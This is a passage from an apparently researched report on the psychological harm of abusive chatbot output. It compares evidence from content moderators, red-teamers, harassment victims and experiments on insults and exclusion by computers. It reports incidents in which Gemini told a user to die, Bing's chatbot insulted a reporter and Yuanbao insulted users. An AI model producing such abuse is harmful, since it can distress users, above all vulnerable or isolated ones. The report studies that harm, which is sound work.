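The last column probably understates how much worse off the African moderators were. Abdelkadir and colleagues counted only moderators who scored about 20 or more. Spence and DeMarco sorted everyone into healthy, low-to-mild and moderate-to-severe, so their top group must include people whom Abdelkadir and colleagues would have classed as moderate and left out.

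The average scores in Africa and at the single company differ by about 11 points, more than twice the difference between moderators with daily and rare exposure at that company. Heavier exposure may explain part of this, since about two-thirds of the African respondents saw distressing content several times a day. But the 15 whom the researchers interviewed also described expired work permits, low pay, and non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from talking about their work. Recruitment through moderators' own online groups may also have drawn in the worst affected.

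Within the African sample, more frequent exposure was still associated with more distress. Distress was 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-step frequency scale, or 5.4 points higher at the top than at the bottom, which is close to the difference that Spence and DeMarco found.

Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2 respectively. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting harm. It could be, but some people may also have left because they were unwell. Unemployment may also contribute to the difference, since across the whole sample, former moderators without another job scored about 4 points worse than those who had found one.

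### From distress to diagnosis

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. They also studied 19 moderators in the United States alongside 26 people in technical support or data labelling, using clinical interviews in which trained interviewers made diagnoses.

On the PTSD questionnaire, 25.9% of the international group and 26.3% of the American moderators scored above the cut-off, compared with 15.4% of the comparison workers, but the difference was not significant. In the interviews, only one of the 19 American moderators (5.3%) had current PTSD, although five had scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. With only 19 people interviewed, the true rate for similar moderators could be anywhere from almost zero to 26%. Still, the gap between the questionnaire and interview results is a good reason not to treat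 questionnaire results as diagnoses.

The same study reports that interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as far more severe than the comparison group's, with an effect size of 1.50. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the moderators averaged only 5.6 on a scale that goes up to 80, and the comparison group's average was bound to be close to zero. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and just one of the 26 comparison workers had one.

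The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, while none of the comparison workers did. A history of major depression was also more common among the moderators (58%) than the comparison workers (27%). However, Gauthier and colleagues did not assess anyone before they took the job, so some of these episodes may have happened before they started.

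The number of hours moderators spent on distressing content each day did not predict symptoms in either group. However, most spent about four hours or less, so their hours varied little, and the researchers caution that longer hours might matter more. The strongest predictor of symptoms was how often people had thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Among the American participants, having such thoughts more often at the start of the study also predicted worse PTSD and depression scores three months later.

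Some moderators become seriously ill. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years of reviewing material that included sexual assault and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks, vivid nightmares and an intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. In Kenya, doctors diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators, according to a Guardian report quoted by Abdelkadir and colleagues. These cases show that moderators can develop PTSD, but not how often they do, because they don't show how many other moderators stayed well.

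### The TaskUs study

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moderators' symptoms rise over time. The study followed 311 full-time moderators at TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, all of whom were taking part in its resilience training. It compared their answers after 0–3, 5–10 and 11–16 months in the job.

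Average secondary traumatic stress hardly changed. It was 21.1, 21.5 and 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or less is low. Burnout rose by 1.16 points between the first and last surveys, and people's satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.55. Both changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.26.

This is better evidence about change than the one-off surveys, but it has serious limits. Although the authors were separate from the team that delivered the training, they all worked for TaskUs, which has an interest in showing that its moderators are safe and its training works.

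TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test, partly to identify people at risk of secondary traumatic stress. The study had no control group because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold support. The scores might therefore have stayed flat because of the training, because of the screening, or because the work would have done these people little harm anyway.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators took part in the last survey. Some of the others had joined too recently, while some may have left the company or stopped answering, and the researchers could not tell which. The 131 had started with an average secondary traumatic stress score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the other 180, as calculated from the published averages. Those who stayed in the study had started out slightly healthier, and if moderators who were getting worse tended to leave, the study would have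 missed them.

Moderators had also been in the job for two months, on average, when they answered the first survey, so the baseline would already include any early rise in symptoms. Among the 131 who stayed, the data fit an average change in symptoms anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7. That rules out a large average deterioration, but not a small one.

Spence and DeMarco compared people with more and less exposure at one point in time, while Savio and colleagues compared the same people over time. Both findings can be true, because a moderator could be more distressed than someone with less exposure and still not get worse over time.

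### People who read or provoke AI text

Some workers read hostile text from AI systems as part of their job. Red-teamers try to make a system produce harmful output so that the developer can fix it. Data labellers tag examples of harmful material, which developers use to train models or filters. The material they see is more like a chatbot's abuse than a violent video is, but there is much less research on these workers than on content moderators. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

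Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries its own risks because workers have to play a malicious character and help create the harmful text. Their paper presents no new data. Its account of red-teamers' experience relies heavily on *AURA* by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers in 2023 and interviewed 22, seven of whom did red-teaming.

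Interviewees described moral injury (distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values) and being constantly on guard in daily life. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk. Red-teamers who were good at drawing out vile output could feel bad about having produced it. Another participant found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts, because "I didn't come up with this".

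The survey results were milder. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. Participants with more hours of exposure tended to sleep worse. Only nine of the 67 participants did red-teaming, and many did several kinds of work, so the averages are weak evidence about red-teamers.

AI developers have asked their own workers how this kind of task affects them, with mixed results. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind asked people who rated toxic text how the task compared with similar work on harmless text. Of these, 30.2% answered at least once that it harmed their well-being "much more", and another 32.1% answered "a bit more" at worst. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported much lower rates for people who tried to make a DeepMind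 chatbot break its rules. They reported a worse effect than from similar tasks in only 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). People who judged finished dialogues did so in 13 of 209 (6.2%).

Part of this difference comes from how the answers were counted. In 2021 DeepMind took each person's most negative answer from several surveys, while the 2.3% is a share of all completed surveys. The material also differed, since the first group was given toxic text to rate and the second could choose what to try. Workers who reviewed similar conversations for Anthropic generally enjoyed the task, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic recommended alternating this work with less harmful tasks and paying for time instead of setting quotas.

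Kenyan moderators at the outsourcing company Sama, which had earlier moderated Facebook content, labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT safer. Abdelkadir and colleagues mention this work as background but did not survey these labellers as a separate group, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of their symptoms. Such data would be useful because the labellers read disturbing text for long periods without the images that complicate most research on moderators.

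### How well the findings carry over to users

The most obvious difference is that a moderator may see disturbing material every day for years, while a user like Vidhay Reddy, whom Gemini told to die, receives one hostile message. In Spence and DeMarco's data, the people most like him are those who saw distressing material less than once a month. Their average CORE-10 score, estimated from the overall average and the differences between groups, was about 9, which is in the non-clinical range. This suggests that occasional exposure rarely leaves lasting distress in people who do this work, though it can't rule out that a single extreme message might.

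A single session of viewing disturbing images can cause immediate distress. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) use a simulation in which volunteers view 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, and decide which ones break a platform's rules. They report that the task consistently increases negative mood and anxiety. They measure these effects straight afterwards, so the simulation doesn't show how long the distress lasts. Viewing 24 disturbing images is also far more exposure than receiving one abusive message from an AI.

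Most moderators see pictures and videos as well as text, and no study of them cleanly separates the effects of text from those of images. The closest comparison comes from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which Pendse and colleagues summarise. Participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, but less than when they could see and hear her. If this applies more widely, text is harmful, but less so than images. But these participants were upset about hurting someone, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people react when a machine insults them.

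Attempts to make images less vivid provide indirect evidence. In one field study that Lewitzka and colleagues review, 76 working moderators saw images in black and white for two weeks and reported more positive mood than before. Another 37 saw blurred images and reported less positive mood. Neither group's negative mood fell, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may imagine the details they can't see, sometimes vividly. Readers of text have to imagine everything, so text isn't necessarily safe just because it shows no gore.

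A bigger problem for the comparison is that moderators mostly see harm to other people, whereas abusive AI outputs target the user. Gauthier and colleagues explain moderators' fear partly through social learning, in which someone who watches another person suffer can come to fear similar situations, even without being in danger. An output like "You are a burden on society" would have to cause harm differently, by changing how the reader feels about himself. Harassment of volunteer moderators is common, but the surveys of paid moderators don't separate abuse aimed at them from the other material they see. Research on online harassment directly studies the harm of being targeted, so it is a better guide here.

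The finding about negative thoughts is still suggestive. People who often thought of themselves as losers had more symptoms, and a message like Gemini's expresses a very similar thought. It might hurt more if the reader already believes it. However, Gauthier and colleagues measured thoughts that people already had, and such thoughts are partly a symptom of depression, so their study can't show that reading an insult causes them.

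Findings on moral injury in red-teamers apply even less well to users. Red-teamers feel responsible because they deliberately produce the vile text, whereas a user who asked for homework help has nothing to feel guilty about. A user who blames himself for provoking the abuse might react similarly, but no study of red-teamers has tested that.

Users also get no warning, whereas moderators expect to see disturbing material and can prepare for it, although the size of this advantage is unknown. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* recounts that the organisers of a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON thought unexpected harmful outputs might be especially upsetting, but this was a precaution rather than a measured effect. Several of the African moderators had applied for what they thought were translation or customer service jobs and learned what the work involved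 only during training. They came from the sample with the worst scores, which fits the idea that warning helps, but their jobs had so many other problems that this is very weak evidence.

Finally, many moderators have access to training, counselling and colleagues who understand the work, while a user may be alone at home, although Reddy had his sister with him. The benefit of formal support is uncertain. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's well-being service had less secondary traumatic stress but no less general distress. In the earlier survey, having supportive colleagues was more clearly linked to lower distress.

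Users can close the chat window, whereas moderators in Africa had to decide on each item and could not skip it, however graphic. But employers can choose whom they expose. TaskUs tests applicants before hiring them, and people who can't bear the work can leave. A chatbot with tens of millions of users will talk to some who are suicidal, and nobody screens them first. The average user probably suffers much less from one abusive message than a moderator does from a year of work, but the most vulnerable users may be in more danger than any moderator in these studies. Averages from a screened workforce are an especially poor guide to that risk.

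### The DSM-5 rule on electronic media

Research on moderators often uses PTSD to measure serious harm, but the diagnostic criteria differ for workers and users. Under DSM-5, one qualifying exposure is "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events, as when police officers repeatedly hear about child abuse. Under this criterion, exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count "unless this exposure is work related" (quoted in Gauthier and colleagues).

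Suppose a chatbot produces the same long, graphic account of a real murder for a paid tester and for a student who asked about something else. Both have nightmares for two months, avoid their computers and struggle to function. A clinician could diagnose the tester with PTSD if they judged the exposure repeated or extreme enough, but could not diagnose the student on that basis.

The rule therefore distorts any comparison of PTSD rates between the two groups. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, all 19 moderators had seen work material that could count as a qualifying trauma, compared with one of the 26 other workers. Even fewer ordinary chatbot users would qualify through what they had read, so a PTSD rate near zero among them would be weak evidence that the text had done no harm.

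Gemini's message would probably not have counted even if Reddy had been a paid tester and the media rule had not applied. It contained no details of anyone's death or injury, and the software could not cause the death that the message called for.

Other diagnoses don't have this restriction. A clinician can diagnose depression without identifying any traumatic event. Someone can be diagnosed with adjustment disorder if they react to a stressful event with unusually strong distress or can't function normally, even if the event wasn't life-threatening. A user whose fear and sleeplessness lasted for weeks after an abusive message might well meet the criteria for adjustment disorder. Studies of users should therefore measure depression, anxiety, sleep and daily functioning directly, and record how long any symptoms last.

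## What does research on online harassment say about abusive messages?

Research on online harassment covers abuse aimed at the reader, which studies of content moderators mostly leave out. In a large US survey, about a quarter of targets found their latest incident very or extremely upsetting. Young people who have experienced cyberbullying have roughly twice the odds of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. But most of these results are correlations, and they concern abuse by people, often repeated, so they only loosely indicate how a single hostile message from a chatbot would affect someone.

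### How many people it reaches, and how much it upsets them

For *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), Pew Research Center asked 10,093 US adults in September 2020 whether they had ever experienced any of six things online: offensive name-calling, deliberate embarrassment, physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment, or harassment over a sustained period. Forty-one percent had experienced at least one, and a quarter had experienced at least one of the last four, which Pew classes as more severe.

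Several newer surveys cover teenagers as well as adults. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), by ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, covers harassment on social media. Lee, Lim and colleagues surveyed 482 teenagers for *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (2026). ASIS International's *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb for U.S. Teenagers* reports figures from the Cyberbullying Research Center.

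| Survey | People asked | Period covered | Share targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 2020 | Ever | 41% |
| ADL | US adults, 2024 | Ever | 56% |
| ADL | US adults, 2024 | Past 12 months, severe harassment only | 22% |
| ADL | US teenagers, 2024 | Past 12 months | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | US teenagers, 2025 | Past four weeks, online or offline | 29.6% |
| ASIS International | US teenagers, 2025 | Past 30 days | Over 30% |

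The definitions differ too much for the table to show a trend. ADL's severe category, for example, includes doxing (publishing someone's private details) and swatting (making a false report to send armed police to someone's home). Still, harassment is clearly common, especially among young people.

Far more people see hostile material than receive it. In Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), a survey of 4,443 UK adults, 77% of internet users had encountered hateful content in the past year. Much of that content was about asylum seekers, ethnic minorities or celebrities, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people were abused directly.

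Pew also asked targets how upsetting their most recent incident was, and 10% said extremely upsetting and another 14% said very upsetting. The answers depended heavily on the type of abuse, according to Pew Research Center's *Characterizing people's most recent online harassment experience* (2021). Among people whose latest incident involved a severe behaviour, 36% were very or extremely upset, compared with 17% of those who had faced only name-calling or embarrassment. The share was about four in ten for incidents that combined several kinds of abuse and 17% for those involving a single kind.

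Women were much more likely than men to be very or extremely upset (34% against 14%). *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024), a representative survey of 1,992 UK adults, found a similar pattern. Men and women reported roughly equal exposure to harmful content, but women reported worse psychological effects. Women were also more often the targets of cyberstalking and image-based abuse, so the kinds of abuse they experienced may explain part of the difference.

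If a person had sent Vidhay Reddy the message that Gemini produced, Pew would probably have classed it as name-calling, because "Please die" expresses a wish rather than a threat. Name-calling is in Pew's milder group, where 17% were very or extremely upset. But most name-calling is surely less vicious than that message, so the share for messages like it could well be closer to the 36% for severe harassment, or higher. Neither figure shows how long the distress lasted.

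Many targets don't consider these incidents harassment. In Pew's survey, 43% used the word for their latest experience, 36% rejected it and the rest were unsure. Those who used it were four times as likely to describe the incident as upsetting, according to Pew Research Center's *Some Americans who have been targeted by troubling behaviors online* (2021). Perhaps seeing an incident as harassment makes it hurt more, but it seems at least as likely that people reserve the word for incidents that hurt.

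### Cyberbullying, self-harm and suicidal thoughts

The most worrying numbers come from studies of young people. *Relationship between peer victimization, cyberbullying, and suicide in children and adolescents* (2014), a meta-analysis led by Mitch van Geel that pooled the results of 34 earlier studies, found that victims of cyberbullying were 3.12 times as likely as other young people to think about suicide, compared with 2.16 times for victims of in-person bullying. But MinnPost (2014) reported the researchers' warning that the cyberbullying figure was based on only three studies.

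A larger review, *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018), gave a lower estimate. It covered 33 papers from 26 studies, with 156,384 participants under 25, and compared victims with non-victims on several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Odds ratio for victims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 16 | 2.15 | 1.70 to 2.71 |
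| Self-harm | 11 | 2.35 | 1.65 to 3.34 |
| Suicide attempts | 10 | 2.57 | 1.69 to 3.90 |

An odds ratio is slightly different from "times as likely". If 10% of non-victims have suicidal thoughts, their odds are 1 to 9. With an odds ratio of 2.15, the odds for victims are 2.15 to 9, a probability of about 19%. That is a large difference, but most victims in this example still have no suicidal thoughts.

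The averages also combine results that differ a lot from study to study. In each of these analyses, more than 90% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The studies defined cyberbullying differently, and many relied on a single yes-or-no question about the past 12 months.

Some studies have found that over 85% of young people involved in either cyberbullying or bullying at school are also involved in the other. To check whether school bullying accounts for the link between cyberbullying and self-harm, John and colleagues looked only at papers that had separated the two or adjusted for face-to-face bullying. The odds ratio for self-harm rose from 2.35 to 3.09. This calculation used only five studies, but it gives no support to the idea that school bullying fully explains the link.

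*Cyber Stalking, Cyber Harassment and Adult Mental Health* (Stevens, Nurse and Arief, 2020) reviewed 43 papers, 42 of which reported harm to victims, including depression, anxiety and panic attacks. The evidence on adults is weaker than that count suggests, partly because the count doesn't measure how large the harm was. The review also searched for papers that mentioned both victims and mental health, which would tend to bring up studies of people who had suffered. Of the 23 papers that reported depression, 13 relied on participants' own descriptions and used no standard scale. Of all 43 papers, 27 studied only people at universities.

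The one nationally representative study in that review found that the link between cyberbullying and poor mental health was strongest in adolescents. This is a reason not to apply the odds ratios for teenagers to a 29-year-old like Reddy.

Results for university students are more mixed. In another review, *The impact of cyberbullying on mental health outcomes amongst university students*, victims had significantly more depression in 16 of the 20 papers that examined it, and significantly more anxiety in 12 of 15. The link with suicidal thoughts and behaviour was significant in only 4 of 9. Small studies can easily miss a real link, so this doesn't rule one out.

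### Which came first?

John and colleagues reviewed 33 papers, of which 28 were cross-sectional and only one followed a cohort over time. They wrote that the literature had not accounted for the possibility that self-harm or suicidal behaviour influences who gets bullied.

Depression could lead teenagers to report more bullying on questionnaires. A depressed teenager may have fewer friends to stand up for them, which makes them an easier target, and may spend more of the night online. They may also remember hostile messages better or read hostility into ambiguous ones.

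An invented example shows how much prior distress could matter. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are already distressed, and that bullies target 30% of them but only 8% of the others. Suppose also that 40% of the distressed teenagers and 8% of the others have suicidal thoughts, and that bullying has no effect on these thoughts. Then 23.5% of the bullied teenagers have suicidal thoughts, compared with 13.1% of the rest. The odds ratio is about 2.0, close to the real one, and is due entirely to prior distress.

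The example needs strong assumptions, and I would not take it as a description of real teenagers.

The research shows that prior distress could explain much of the association. Only four of the papers used matching or a similar method to make victims and non-victims comparable.

Longitudinal studies link cyberbullying to later depressive symptoms. *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents* found that victims of cyberbullying in a large US cohort had more depressive symptoms a year later. The same paper cites a study of Chinese ninth graders in which cyberbullying predicted depressive symptoms two and five years later.

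In at least some cohorts, the link between bullying and later suicidality seems to weaken when researchers account for how participants were doing at the start of the study. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* reviews five studies of peer bullying and later self-harm or suicidality. In the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which followed American children into adulthood, bullying had a weaker effect on suicidality than on depression or anxiety, and the effect on suicidality did not always remain significant after full adjustment for earlier psychiatric problems and family adversity. Larger cohorts produced stronger results, and in Burkina Faso bullying predicted self-harm over a one-year follow-up.

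Bullying therefore probably causes some lasting harm, though less than the cross-sectional odds ratios suggest. Most of these studies cover bullying in general, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm comes from online messages.

Future studies of chatbots will face a similar problem. Unhappy users may write about grim subjects, and if grim conversations make hostile output more likely, these users will receive more of it, even though a language model doesn't target people for being unhappy.

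### The effect of a single message

Isolating the effect of one message would take a randomised experiment, and the main reviews provide little evidence of that kind. Every paper that John and colleagues included was observational, and they consider it unethical to manipulate people's exposure to cyberbullying. They also excluded a study that asked young people whether they had ever felt hurt by a message they saw online. The question didn't imply that this had happened more than once, or that the message was directed at them. The exclusion is sensible in a review of bullying, but it leaves out evidence about the kind of event that most resembles an unprompted abusive message from a chatbot.

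Psychologists insult volunteers in laboratory experiments, for instance by returning an essay with a scathing comment, usually to study anger and aggression. These experiments provide little evidence about how an insult affects a person's sleep that night, or how it affects someone who is already suicidal.

Pew's figure for incidents with only one kind of abuse is a poor substitute for data on single messages, because one kind of abuse can still mean dozens of messages. The surveys and reviews therefore give no usable estimate of how much a single message hurts or how long the effect lasts. Reddy's account doesn't provide one either, because it is compatible with almost any average effect.

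### What makes harassment harmful, and how much of it applies to Gemini

Researchers usually define bullying as intentional aggression, repeated over time, against someone who can't easily defend themselves. But *Cyberharassment Victimization on Three Continents* notes that cyberharassment can occur without intent, repetition or an imbalance of power. Online abuse may be worse when it has a wide audience, or when the sender knows the target or might act on a threat, but the Gemini message has few of these features.

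In a Danish cohort covered by the review of longitudinal studies, the risk of later suicidal thoughts and self-harm rose with the number of times at which adolescents reported being bullied. *Networks of Negativity* adds that cyberbullying can continue at any hour. Reddy received one message, and Yuanbao's first known target received insults twice within two hours, which is very far from a campaign of harassment.

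Some surveys count only deliberate cruelty. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told children to answer yes only if they thought the other person had really wanted to humiliate them or make them feel bad. Gemini's message would not count by that standard, since a language model can produce abuse without wanting anything. This does not settle whether it matters to readers that the sender is a machine.

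Part of the imbalance of power in bullying is that a bullied child often can't leave the school or the group chat. Reddy could close the window and never use Gemini again, but leaving is harder for someone who depends on a chatbot for company or work.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Teens taunted by bullies are more likely to consider, attempt suicide* (2014), Van Geel suggested that cyberbullying may hurt more because victims feel denigrated in front of a wider audience. The only other person who saw Gemini's message at the time was Reddy's sister, who was on his side. Millions may have read it later, but the family chose to publish it, and the embarrassment fell mainly on Google. Van Geel also suggested that material stored online can make victims relive the experience, which applies better here because a chat log is easy to reopen.

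NOW's *Online Abuse of Women Escalating*, a January 2026 survey of 10,000 American women, found that almost half of those who had experienced online abuse feared for their physical safety. This fear makes sense when the sender is a person who might find out where they live, but Gemini had no way to harm Reddy physically.

A sender who knows the target can choose insults that fit, but it is less clear that this leads to worse symptoms. *Victims of Known and Unknown Cyberstalkers* (Begotti, Ghigo and Acquadro Maran, 2022) compared 127 Italian victims who knew their stalker with 115 who were stalked by a stranger. Depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly, but victims who knew their stalker reported sadness and a loss of trust in others more often. Gemini's insults, such as "a burden on society", could be addressed to anyone, whereas Bing's chatbot insulted the reporter O'Brien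 about his height and teeth.

Three features of the Gemini message may still have made it worse, and harassment research has little to say about two of them.

The first is direct address. The opening words singled out the reader, which made the message very hard to read as a stray passage about someone else. Messages can affect how people see themselves. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, messages or communications. But that question covered much more than insults, including posts that merely invited comparison.

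The effect of surprise is harder to assess. Three-quarters of the harassment targets Pew surveyed said their latest incident happened on social media, and half had at some point been harassed over their political views. People who argue about politics online may half expect abuse, unlike a student who asks a chatbot a true-or-false question about grandparents. Surprise probably makes the first few minutes worse, but it may help afterwards, because an unexpected message is easier to dismiss as a malfunction.

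The chatbot's authority could also increase or reduce the harm. People consult a chatbot because they expect its answers to be roughly right. If it has just explained a homework problem correctly, the user may take its statement that they are a waste of resources more seriously than the same statement from a stranger. But the statement was such an absurd answer to the question that the user might have immediately stopped trusting the system.

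### Does this research overstate or understate the harm?

Research on online harassment probably overstates the harm of a single abusive message from a machine. The Gemini message lacked most of the features thought to make harassment harmful. Even with those features present in many cases, three-quarters of the harassment targets Pew surveyed were not very upset by their latest incident. The links with self-harm come from young people who had been bullied, often both online and in person, and prior distress probably inflates those links. An odds ratio of 2.35 therefore does not show that one abusive output doubles a user's odds of self-harm.

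Research on online harassment may understate the harm to an isolated user who confides in a chatbot every day. Several features of harassment that are otherwise missing from chatbot abuse could be present in this case. The chatbot may have months of confessions to draw on, and a user who leaves it may lose their main source of comfort. Begotti and colleagues' finding about sadness and lost trust may be relevant here, because abuse from a confidant is also a betrayal.

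Isolation may also matter because a user whose only friend is the chatbot has nobody else to ask whether its insult was fair. Other targets of harassment can show the message to a friend, as Reddy could show his to his sister. John and colleagues note that victims of cyberbullying are less likely to seek help than victims of traditional bullying. But none of the studies they reviewed tested whether support from family or friends weakens the link between cyberbullying and self-harm, so it is plausible but unproven that company protects people.

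Surveys may also miss some of the people who suffered most. Stevens and colleagues point out that some victims cope by withdrawing from technology, so they are unlikely to answer an online questionnaire. One victim in their review had "quit the internet totally", and another still had flashbacks when opening her inbox.

For most adults, I think the first reading is closer to the truth.

A single outburst from a homework tool should upset a student less than a comparable message from a person who means it. For an isolated user, the closest human comparison may be abuse by a partner. Of the 43 papers in Stevens and colleagues' review, the only one that found no link between online abuse and well-being was about abuse between people who were dating. One null result is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that such abuse is harmless. It also doesn't show how a message urging suicide affects a reader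 who is already considering it.

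## Does abuse hurt when the reader knows a machine wrote it?

Hostile words can upset people even when they know a machine produced them. In one small experiment, a rude chatbot raised users' negative feelings by about one standard deviation. Knowing the source is a machine may reduce anger and shame, but criticism from AI may damage people's confidence more than the same criticism from a manager. These experiments all use mild treatment and mostly measure reactions within minutes, so they are weak evidence about a message as extreme as the one Gemini produced.

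### Social rules and missing minds

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers are people. When a machine uses language and takes turns, people fall back on habits they learned from dealing with each other, before they have thought about what the machine is.

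Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, describe several of the experiments behind this theory. In one, participants learned a series of facts from a computer, were tested on them, and then rated the computer's performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer were kinder, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Afterwards they denied having been polite to it. The researchers would see the answers in every condition, so a wish to please them probably doesn't explain the difference.

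In an experiment on flattery, participants played a guessing game with a computer and suggested questions it could use in future, and the computer praised their suggestions. The researchers told some participants that the praise was preprogrammed and had nothing to do with what they had written. These participants still felt better than people who received a neutral message, and their responses did not differ from those of participants who thought they had earned the praise. Insults could plausibly make people feel worse in the same way, even when they know the insults are empty.

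The opposing view is that an insult hurts only if there is a mind behind it, because the hurt comes from learning that somebody holds you in contempt. Visitors usually laugh when a parrot squawks "idiot" at them. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a related point in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but you won't resent the accident in the same way.

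A machine's lack of ill will is a better reason not to resent its abuse than to expect the abuse to be harmless. Strawson points out that having your hand stepped on can hurt as much when it's an accident as when it's done out of contempt, even though you would resent the accident less. An abusive message can frighten people before they think about its source, or repeat something they already fear is true. Bing's insults unsettled the reporter O'Brien even though he knew the software had no feelings about him. Readers may also be unsure whether a machine is responsible. Many people who saw Yuanbao's insults guessed that an exasperated employee had typed them.

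Experimenters can test the disagreement by treating all participants the same way and changing only who seems to be responsible. If an insult hurts only when people believe a mind is behind it, participants should react much less when they think the source is a machine. If people respond to social cues automatically, their beliefs about the source should make little difference.

### Cyberball

The best-known experiments of this kind involve exclusion without insults. In *The Pain of Exclusion*, a Scientific American article, a researcher recalls that his group began with real ball games and then moved to a computer version called Cyberball.

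The participant sees an animated hand, which represents them, and two or more cartoon characters. The experimenter says that the characters are other people connected over the internet and that the game tests visual imagination, but a program controls all the characters. When the ball comes to the participant, they click on the player who should get it next. In the inclusion version with two other players, the program throws the ball to the participant about a third of the time. In the usual exclusion version, the participant gets the ball once or twice at the start and then watches the others throw it to each other.

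After a few minutes the participant fills in a questionnaire about their mood and four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense that their existence is meaningful. The experimenter then explains the deception.

Exclusion has a large immediate effect on these scores. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants, Hartgerink and colleagues put the average effect at more than 1.4 standard deviations. But the standard game leads participants to believe the other players are human, so this average doesn't show how much exclusion by a machine hurts.

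Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make exclusion too trivial to hurt. They told some participants that they were playing against a computer. Exclusion still lowered satisfaction of all four needs, about as much as when participants believed the other players were people. According to Grekin and colleagues, participants also became angry, and the effects appeared even when the researchers had told them that a script determined every throw.

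This is the strongest evidence that people react automatically, but the questionnaire may exaggerate how much they suffered. A player who never gets the ball has less control over the game, so a lower control score partly describes what happened. That explanation works less well for self-esteem and meaning, since players have no reason to think less of themselves because of a scripted game.

Weschke and Niedeggen (2013), in *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*, made the human players more convincing. Fifteen participants played the usual internet version, while another fifteen sat in a room with two people who pretended to play. Everyone played a fair round and then one in which they received only 17% of the throws.

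After the unfair round, the internet group largely suspected that the other players were computer-generated, with average agreement of 4.07 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the group that had company in the room. Yet exclusion reduced the sense of belonging by a similar amount in both groups, from 3.80 to 2.53 in the internet group and from 4.16 to 2.67 in the other.

With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because both groups were more likely to suspect a computer in the unfair round than in the fair one. Being left out may have led some participants to decide that the players were fake, perhaps as a way to feel better about it.

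*Social pain by non-social agents* (Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder, 2022) reports that exclusion by a computer hurts people and provokes them to punish the source. However, the Cyberball results may not apply to every kind of bad treatment. Weschke and Niedeggen cite experiments with other tasks in which people's emotions depended heavily on whether they thought they were dealing with a human or a computer. Grekin and colleagues conclude that social reactions to computers are consistently detectable but smaller than reactions to people. Exclusion may be unusual because people can feel left out without attributing any particular motive to the other players.

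### Robots that ignore or disparage people

*Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) studied exclusion in a more realistic conversation. Thirty-five international students did practice job interviews in German, in groups of five, with a humanoid robot that chose whom to question. Students' feelings of being ignored rose sharply once they received less than about 11% of the robot's attention, where an equal share would have been 20%.

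Students who felt more ignored also reported worse mood and less fulfilled social needs. But the amount of attention they actually received was not significantly linked to their change in mood. Students who were already anxious about speaking German may have felt both more ignored and more miserable. The study had no human interviewer for comparison.

Most of the students thought that where they stood influenced the robot more than what they said. Arlinghaus and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed exclusion by robots on technical limits or programming rather than personal rejection, and suggest that this might reduce the effects of exclusion. An insult could likewise hurt a user less if they see it as a malfunction.

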